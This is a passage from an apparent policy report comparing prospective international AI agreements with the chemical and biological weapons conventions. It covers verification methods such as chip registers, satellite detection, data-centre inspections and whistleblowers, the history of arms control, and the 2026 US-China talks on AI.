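General rules last longer, but people are less certain how the rules apply to them. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations can be sure that it is below the EU's threshold, but less sure that the Commission won't designate its model anyway. Large companies can pay lawyers to estimate that risk, whereas a small one may give up a harmless project or ignore the rule.

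Officials have the same difficulty. Kelle points out that a chemist can usually tell whether a molecule belongs to one of the CWC's broad families, but the people who carry out the treaty day to day are often not chemists and prefer a list of names they can check. Software could make the comparison for them, but someone would first have to build tools that non-chemists can use and persuade governments to accept them.

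Broad rules also catch things nobody meant to ban. The park's rule against vehicles covers cars, but it may also cover ambulances and electric wheelchairs. The CWC avoids this problem with its list of permitted purposes, so a waterworks can keep its chlorine. A general rule against dangerous AI would need similar exceptions for safety testing and medical research. Regulators would then need a way to tell honest researchers from people who only claim to be doing research.

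These problems are easier to manage in domestic law. If the Commission and a developer disagree about whether a model poses a systemic risk, the EU's courts can decide, and their judgment will guide later developers. The tear gas dispute lasted for decades partly because no court had the authority to settle it. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore need to agree on who interprets its general terms, or expect similar disputes.

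States might also struggle to agree on general terms. Canfil expects states confident of a lasting technological lead to prefer narrow rules, which leave their future inventions unrestricted. If so, the countries with the best AI developers would have the most reason to insist on narrow rules, and countries that are behind would have to persuade them to accept broader ones.

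## Whether anyone could check that AI rules are kept

Even well-drafted rules do little to restrain rival states if neither can tell whether the other is complying. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five arms control and export control arrangements, including the CWC and the BWC, and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. How feasible verification is depends on whether AI is more like chemicals or germs, which are much harder to inspect.

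### Chemicals, pathogens and AI compared

AI has two columns in this comparison because training a frontier model is very different from storing and running a finished one.

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Training a frontier model | A finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authorities can physically control | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Pathogen samples, laboratories and some equipment | Advanced chips and data centres | The computers that run it, but hardly the file itself |
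| Smallest hidden effort that matters | Kilograms for terrorists, tonnes for an army | One small laboratory | Thousands of chips for months, and fewer each year for a given ability | One copy and a few servers, or a laptop for a small model |
| Whether it copies itself | No | Yes, except for toxins | No | Not normally, but anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost |
| How civilian and forbidden work differ | Purpose and amount | Purpose, often with the same equipment | What the chips are computing | What users ask it to do |
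| Actors who matter | Several thousand inspectable plants | Many laboratories, hospitals and companies | A few developers and cloud companies | Everyone with a copy |
| Traces of a breach | Residues that show up in samples | Illness and genetic evidence, which can look natural | Heat, power use, purchases and staff | Often none until somebody uses it |

Large-scale AI training, like chemical production, needs big sites and special inputs from few suppliers. By November 2026, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%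 of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Some writers therefore treat chips as the counterpart of the CWC's precursors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes copying much of the OPCW's system, with records of chip use, audits of major data centres and challenge inspections of suspicious ones. But chips, unlike precursors, are not used up. A factory that turns thiodiglycol into mustard gas has less thiodiglycol afterwards, so its stock no longer matches its records. A data centre that trains a forbidden model still has all its chips, so inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used as well as where they are.

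A finished model is more like a pathogen. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Every copy works as well as the original, so confiscating one leaves the others usable. An inspector would have as much trouble finding the file in a building as finding a vial of anthrax, and a thief could send the file abroad without leaving the building.

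Unlike a virus, though, a model does nothing until it runs on a computer, and even an AI agent that copied itself would need other machines to run on. Serving a large model to millions of people, or running thousands of copies as agents, takes a data centre, so controlling chips can limit mass use even after the model has leaked. Chip controls do much less to stop someone who needs only a few dangerous answers, which a handful of servers could produce.

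Developers can also change software after an inspection, which is much harder with a weapon. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left for missiles banned by a 1987 treaty. A missile stayed the same after it passed the gate, but a developer can train a model further or remove its safeguards the day after it passes a safety test. Inspectors could detect the change by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the model's file. But the fingerprints wouldn't show whether the change was dangerous, and developers make harmless changes all the time.

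Andersson Sundén and colleagues also contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This overstates the difference, because most of what OPCW inspectors check, including thiodiglycol, is legal and useful. But an inspector can identify thiodiglycol with an instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no equivalent measurement for AI would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to interpret models' internal workings, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

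### Registers of chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or undeclared data centres. Several depend on knowing where the chips are. A register would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from manufacture to disposal, so a chip that disappeared on the way to a declared data centre would leave a gap in the records.

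Inspectors could begin with a few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Their scheme would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, so China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors or close them.

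A register would miss many chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for several very large clusters. Smugglers could add to that number, since an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, costs about $30,000 and fits in a suitcase.

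Nobody runs an international register, and Epoch AI's estimates are probably the nearest public substitute. They are useful for judging who has most of the computing power, but they were never meant to detect cheating. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no definitive breakdown of ownership and assigns "a significant minority" of the total to unnamed "Other" customers.

### Satellites and electricity records

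Governments could also look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Even private researchers can find many of these sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then estimate their size from building permits and company documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this work had located 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

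Small sites are much harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of New Carlisle's capacity, and its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A power company would easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

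The 10,000-chip limit relies on one analysis, which tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, though four is a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Wasil and colleagues note that a government can hide a site by building it underground or pumping its heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

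A site with 10,000 H100s is small compared with the biggest data centres but could still break many proposed rules. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that, a fairly typical rate for a training run, the site would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and Illinois's 10²⁶ in under ten months. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could also reach the EU's threshold in under ten months.

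How much hidden chips matter depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could break the lowest limit in a month, while even 10,000 would need eight years to break the highest.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A hidden cluster of a fixed size therefore falls further behind the largest sites each year. But efficiency gains let it train models with abilities that once needed a much larger site. So governments would find it easier to check a promise not to go beyond the best existing models than a permanent ban on a particular ability.

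### Inspections of data centres

Inspectors at a known data centre could check the chips' serial numbers against a register, look for tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves could be ready in under two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. Such monitoring would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips, but not what the chips were computing.

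To find that out, inspectors would need help from the developer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several steps:

1. The developer declares each large computing job and keeps its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals.
2. Inspectors pick parts of the training run at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results.
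3. Meters on the power supply help them estimate whether the chips did much more work than the declared jobs required.
4. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record samples of the data passing between chips, which inspectors compare with the declaration.

A determined cheat might still get past these checks. Power readings are imprecise, so a small forbidden job could fall within the margin of error, and a developer could try to fake records that would pass the repeat run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. This would make it harder to send out the results of secret work, though it would not directly prevent the work itself. Somebody would still have to search the site for hidden transmitters.

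Engineers have tried these methods only on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes Amodo's own pilot, which uses taps and repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this equipment and wants others to fund the field. In another test, run by the start-up Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are far simpler than checking a hostile government's data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

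*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, a treaty could rely on a cruder check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and that inspectors confirm the chips stay off. This is much easier to check, but it could leave billions of dollars' worth of equipment idle, including chips that were being used within the rules.

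Somebody also has to order an inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have avoided requesting challenge inspections, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that suspicious readings, such as unexplained computing activity, should trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would no longer have to accuse one another in public, but they would have to agree in advance on what counts as suspicious and accept some visits caused by false alarms.

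### Reporting built into chips

Chip makers could build some of the checks into the chips. Under one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a chip would run only approved control software, which would produce a signed record of each job and the code, data and model involved. Inspectors could check the records without seeing the model. Chips could also report their location, or how many others they were connected to. In principle, built-in checks would reveal more than any other method and require fewer visits from inspectors.

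The difficulty is preventing owners from tampering with the chips. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the graphics cards Nvidia introduced in 2021, which detected and slowed a common type of cryptocurrency mining so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. But Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners could get around it on most of the others. An owner with a government's resources would be much more capable of defeating such limits than the miners were.

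More expensive security chips have failed as well. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China might also suspect that American chips contained a hidden off switch, and the United States might doubt reports from Chinese ones. Several companies already make AI chips with some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a serious attack.

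### Outside evaluators

Some rules are about what a model can do, not how much computing went into it. To check a ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens, somebody has to test the models. Evaluators could detect dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in the models they receive. They would miss models that the developer concealed and changes it made after testing. They would also miss abilities that their tests failed to bring out, so harmless answers in a test don't prove that a model can't give dangerous ones.

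In ordinary practice, developers use outside evaluation more than any other check. Britain's AISI already tests frontier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. But these arrangements rely mostly on the developer's consent, and none gives a rival government's evaluators a right of access.

An international body would also struggle to hire good evaluators. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, and they say it already loses expertise as a result. Evaluators on loan from companies would know more about the newest models, but they might hesitate to embarrass a future employer.

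### Whistleblowers

People inside a project can reveal almost any violation, including a hidden site or a falsified test. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers publicly credited on several models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as workers who build and maintain data centres.

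Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and financial rewards can encourage people to report wrongdoing. Wasil and colleagues describe an American case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. California's frontier AI law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

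A large workforce does not guarantee that a secret programme will be exposed. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West learned its true scale only from defectors. A government that treats contact with foreign inspectors as espionage can silence most of its employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should meet staff regularly in person, so that a potential whistleblower would not stand out by asking for a meeting. They also warn that AI could take over much of the engineering work, leaving fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

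### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

An inspection that reassures a rival can also give it useful information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recalls that American drug companies raised a similar objection to the BWC protocol. AI developers have even more to lose, because stolen model weights are a finished product, while someone who learns how a chemical plant works still has to build one. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work that no government would show to a rival.

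The CWC protects confidential information by limiting what inspectors can see and take away. Routine inspections concentrate on the declared plant, and for many plants a written agreement specifies in advance which areas and records inspectors may examine. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that still apply after they leave the OPCW. When they analyse a sample, they can set the software to show only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, which lets them detect a nerve agent without learning the formulas of the company's commercial products.

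In a challenge inspection, the host can use "managed access" to protect sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, remove confidential papers and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. This protects most of the site, but hiding something is still risky because the host doesn't know which rooms the inspectors will pick.

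Random selection would work well for counting and examining chips. Under the 2025 proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering without seeing any model. Declaring where data centres are would probably be acceptable too. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

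Testing a model is harder, since the developer wants to hide the weights and the evaluator wants to hide the questions. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass, and questions about weapons might themselves be dangerous. "Confidential computing" can protect both sides. Each side encrypts its material, the chip unlocks it only for a program both have approved, and the program releases only a limited result, such as pass or fail. AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Another option is a small cluster where inspectors control the machines and the developer controls everything that leaves the building.

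These methods resemble the OPCW's restricted chemical analysis, but they have an extra weakness because evaluators have no library of dangerous abilities to match results against. Chemists agree on what sarin is, so a match with their library settles the question. A good evaluator often needs to follow up on a strange answer, and Baker and colleagues warn that testing a model this freely makes it harder to keep the developer's secrets. A fixed test protects those secrets better but is more likely to miss something new.

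The CWC's inspection timetable would also work badly for AI. In a challenge inspection, the host country can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, and traces of a nerve agent may survive a hurried clean-up, but data centre staff could erase a model or send it elsewhere in that time. Inspectors would need network taps, meters or tamper-proof records in place before any suspicion arose, so data centres would have to accept much more permanent monitoring than chemical plants do.

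Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Although the CWC gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, the American law that implements it lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate also insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. Other members have tolerated these exceptions, perhaps because few of them believe that the United States is secretly making nerve gas. But China and the United States would each have much more reason to worry that the other was running a secret AI project, and similar exceptions in an AI treaty could keep inspectors out of the data centres that mattered most. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness if they think AI is more dangerous.

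## Whether states will give up a technology they find useful

Inspections matter only if governments want limits on AI. Critics of the weapons comparison doubt that they will, and this is probably their best argument. They say states gave up poison gas and germ weapons because these had little military use, whereas AI is valuable to both armies and economies. If they are right, the treaties show only that states will give up weapons they don't want. War on the Rocks (2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting advice, self-steering vehicles and routine office work among AI's military uses. The same article notes that China aims in its latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

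Hardly anyone disputes that AI is valuable, but it is less clear that chemical and biological weapons were useless, or that governments never limit weapons they value.

### What makes arms control succeed

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) studies attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. It concludes that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether the limit can work in practice.

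In deciding whether they want one, states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians indiscriminately or threatens the political order. Military value counts for most, since states care above all about their own security. Whether a limit can work then depends on four conditions:

- **Clarity.** Everyone must know what the rule forbids. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule that allows a weapon against some targets but not others.
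- **Ability to comply.** Armies must be able to keep the rule in a real war. Limits on submarines and bombers failed partly because crews could not follow them without losing much of the weapon's value.
- **Verification.** States must be able to check on one another, with or without inspectors.
- **Number of states.** The fewer countries that have to agree, the better.

Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them find them too effective to give up. Scharre and Lamberth argue that useful weapons get banned too. Gas would still help an army, because the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states give up that advantage because they consider gas cruel and expect an enemy to retaliate with it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than law or foreign criticism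 does.

Their criteria build on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both think that effective weapons are the hardest to control. Watts considers every kind of regulation and focuses on features of the weapon itself, such as whether armies already use it widely, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, and whether it would upset the balance of power. Powerful states often try to restrict a disruptive weapon, but he thinks they rarely succeed. Crootof studies only bans and gives more weight to whether a weapon is the only way to do something, how narrow and clear the ban is, and which countries join. Watts's account is discouraging for AI, which is disruptive and increasingly common in armies, but Crootof's leaves more hope for a narrow ban on a use that armies could do without.

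Applied to four cases, Scharre and Lamberth's criteria give roughly these results, though some of the ratings are open to argument:

| Criterion | Poison gas | Germ weapons | All military AI | AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Moderate, but low against an enemy with masks and gas | Doubtful, because they are slow and unpredictable | Very high | Low, because leaders would lose control |
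| Perceived horror | High | High | Low for most uses | High |
| Clarity | High, apart from tear gas | High for weapons, low for defensive research | Low, with no agreed definition of AI | Fairly high, though AI advice blurs the line |
| Ability to comply | High | High | Low, since armies use AI for ordinary tasks | High |
| Verification | Good for large stocks and for use in battle | Poor | Poor | Very poor |
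| States needed | Many | Many | Many | Nine |

A ban on all military AI does badly on every test. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise by nineteenth-century governments to fight without any industrial technology, which would have raised absurd questions about whether troops could travel by train. But those governments did make rules about particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets and gas shells. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise did not require states to give up chemistry. The critics compare AI as a whole to gas, but chemistry is a fairer comparison.

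This reply applies to rules against particular uses of AI, but not to proposals to cap the training of frontier models. Such a cap would also hold back medical research, software and other beneficial uses of the models. Neither weapons convention requires its members to give up comparable benefits.

The main weakness of the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is verification, since no rival could see inside a country's command system. Verification may matter less here than for a rule that a government would gain by breaking, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision in human hands.

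The criteria are more useful for organising the evidence than for predicting results. Scharre and Lamberth give no formula for weighing one against another, so an analyst can easily make them fit a known outcome. Military value can also change. Gas may be worth less today partly because armies that never expected to use it stopped improving it.

### Limits on weapons that states valued

Some of the history supports the critics. Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least for use against Christians, but European armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century. Japan, however, largely turned away from firearms for about 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth, relying on a book by Noel Perrin, write that its rulers moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them salaries and ordered only a few hundred guns a year. Perrin probably exaggerated, since other historians have found that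 villagers kept many guns to protect their crops. Japan was also at peace and faced no serious foreign threat for most of that time. When American warships arrived in 1853, its coastal cannons were more than 200 years old, and it soon began to rearm.

Governments have also limited weapons they valued highly, provided that strong rivals did the same. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets to avoid an expensive arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles during the Cold War, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of shorter-range ones. These agreements involved few countries, and the weapons were large enough that other countries could count them.

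Most of them were also temporary. Japan left the naval system in the 1930s, the 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Even so, each agreement lasted more than a decade. They suggest that states will accept limits on something useful if their rivals are bound too, but will usually agree only to reduce it rather than give it up.

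### Why armies held back gas in the Second World War

Gas is a good test of the critics' claim about usefulness. The main combatants in the Second World War had large stocks of it and had used it only a generation earlier. They broke most other limits on warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning and bombing cities, yet they hardly used gas against one another. Historians disagree about how much of this restraint was due to fear of retaliation, lack of preparation or moral taboo.

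There is plenty of evidence that fear of retaliation discouraged the use of gas in the Second World War. In 1940 Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on German cities and called it "absurd to consider morality". They advised against it, mainly because they thought gas would not win the war and Germany would retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. The Allies kept gas close to the front in case Germany used it first. An American ship was secretly carrying mustard gas when German bombers hit it in the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, and dozens of people died from exposure to the gas.

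The armies were also poorly prepared. Gas slows an attacker who must cross contaminated ground, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that gas did not fit the way most officers wanted to fight, so they never pressed for the stocks and training needed for large-scale use.

Richard Price, another political scientist, thinks these explanations are incomplete. Armies prepare to use many weapons that invite retaliation, so their reluctance to prepare for gas still needs explaining. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he traces this reluctance to the Hague Declaration of 1899, which delegates accepted partly because gas shells did not yet exist and they seemed to be giving up little. The declaration did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but it and later treaties put gas in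 a separate category, so that anyone who used it needed a special excuse. Price doubts that gas is inherently more repulsive than other weapons, given what shells and flamethrowers do to people. On his account, the taboo grew out of political accidents and then helped to keep armies unprepared for gas warfare.

The Pacific war in 1945 is the best evidence for his view. Japan could barely retaliate by then, and senior American officers, including the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, considered using gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but Franklin Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and neither he nor Harry Truman approved its use. Truman did approve the atomic bomb, so horror alone cannot explain why the United States held back from using gas.

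The taboo did little to protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used mustard gas and other chemical agents in China from the late 1930s, against soldiers who had few masks and no comparable weapons. In October 1941 it used mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent, on Chinese troops attacking the city of Yichang. In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan continued, and Japan never used gas on a similar scale against American forces. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany used gas extensively during the war but never against powers that could respond in kind. Its victims were prisoners, most of them Jews murdered in death camps.

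Price can explain some of these exceptions. Europeans linked the ban to ideas of civilised warfare, so it gave less protection to peoples their enemies considered inferior. But fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation of who was gassed. The taboo is a more convincing explanation of American restraint in 1945, when that fear had mostly gone.

Neither the threat of retaliation nor the taboo that restrained the use of gas would transfer easily to AI. Soldiers know when an enemy has used gas against them and can retaliate with gas, whereas a government might not learn for years that a rival had secretly trained a forbidden model. The suffering that gas caused in the First World War also strengthened the taboo against it. AI has caused nothing comparable, and most people know it as a useful product.

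### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. He renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and kept the American stockpile.

Nixon said he renounced biological weapons because they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including possible global epidemics. His government also doubted that it needed them, since nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and a disease that takes days to disable anyone is of little help in a battle. These doubts support the critics, as does his decision to keep the chemical stockpile, which his generals valued more.

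The United States renounced germ weapons even though its officials thought they could work. Trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over very large areas. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, argued that this potential was a reason to give them up. Germ weapons might one day let poor countries threaten a superpower cheaply, so the United States would be safer if nobody developed them. It could do without them because it had nuclear weapons, which most other countries lacked.

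Nixon's decision therefore served American interests, but it does not show that the weapons were worthless. The same reasoning could apply to AI systems that help people make pathogens, since terrorists and weak states would gain more from such help than the United States or China would. It applies much less to frontier AI in general, which mostly strengthens the countries that lead in it. American restraint also did not persuade the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the ban.

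A state's interest in biological weapons can also change. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton agrees that these weapons are slow and unpredictable, but argues that governments judge them in light of wider aims such as security and prestige. He sees a risk that if the United States tries to lock China out of advanced AI, Chinese leaders will view this as a threat and become more suspicious of American intentions in biology too.

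### Lewis's case against an agreement

Some people who want an AI treaty would start with biological weapons, where the common interest seems clearest. Calls for a treaty grew in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. Lewis argued on 31 August that these calls ignored what governments were willing to do.

Lewis thinks an agreement would require governments to fear the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They must also agree that they need to act on it, and he saw little sign of this in Beijing or Moscow. The talks must be small, because every additional country makes agreement harder. Lewis would keep them out of the United Nations and would not let company executives take part as the equals of states. An agreement without China would have little value, but he warns that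 China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis also doubts that AI changes much. He says biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. AI might help somebody design a more sophisticated weapon, but using it would be just as difficult and unattractive. He would therefore ask what governments need to add to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

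Several of Lewis's examples are wrong. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The salad bar is a real case from 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. But the subway attack, by Aum Shinrikyo, used sarin, a chemical weapon. Lewis also leaves out Japan's germ attacks on China, the American anthrax letters of 2001 and the German agents who infected horses and mules during the First World War.

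He also writes that the United States "inadvertently" bombed a medicine factory in Sudan that it suspected of making biological weapons. The United States destroyed the factory deliberately, with missiles, in August 1998, and it suspected the factory of making chemical weapons. Officials said a soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, but many experts later disputed this. The case still supports his point that satellite images and soil samples can mislead.

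These corrections weaken his argument without overturning it. Biological attacks have been rare, and germs can harm the side that releases them. Japanese soldiers reportedly fell ill in large numbers in 1942 after entering an area their own army had contaminated. But this danger varies with the disease, and anthrax, for example, hardly ever spreads from person to person. The danger may also deter a government much more than it deters a terrorist who expects to die. And AI might reduce the practical difficulties as well as help with design. The laboratory trial of 2025 was too small to rule that out.

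Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more hopeful about biology than Lewis. He hoped governments could agree to ban biological weapons made with AI, but doubted they would accept a speed limit on AI itself. Scharre and Lamberth's criteria also suggest that a ban is more feasible. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have better pathogens, whereas a speed limit would require both to give up something valuable and trust the other to do the same. But the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons, whether or not AI helps design them. A new agreement would be useful only if it added something, such as shared safeguards for AI models or compulsory screening of DNA orders.

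### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments discussed AI within weeks of Lewis's article. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue in the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

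Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In its summary, the United States announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China said more vaguely in its own summary that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI".

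*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the notification system was still not operating and communication relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent hoped to use the next summit to work out how the countries would warn each other and share methods of testing advanced models.

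Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This went further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

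But the new commitment is vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi only as wanting to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, points out that the American government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Under the looser reading, an army could let AI choose hundreds of targets and still keep the promise.

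Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

In early December the results stand as follows:

| Item | Legally binding | Anyone checking | In operation |
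|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | No | No | A stated policy of both countries |
| AI dialogue | No | Does not apply | One meeting in September, with another planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel | No | No | Not by mid-November, apart from contact between officials |
| Human control of major military operations | No | No | No published rules |
| Joint guardrails | No | No | Announced only |

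The November date for the dialogue comes from United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Neither government appears to have published any results from it.

The two countries kept competing meanwhile. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. Bessent said that the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right, and that could be why the agreement was possible, since neither country had to give up a chip, a model or a planned weapon.

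### Whether confidence-building is worth much

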